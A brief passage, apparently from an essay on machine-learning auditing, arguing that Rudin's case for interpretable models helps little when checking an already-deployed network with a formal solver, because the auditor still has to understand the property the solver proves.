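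Rudin's advice is less useful to someone who has to check a network that is already in use. Training a different model doesn't show an auditor whether a company's network is safe. A solver can check the network using a tree or a proof that no person could read, but the auditor has to understand the rule that the solver proves in order to judge whether it is the right requirement.
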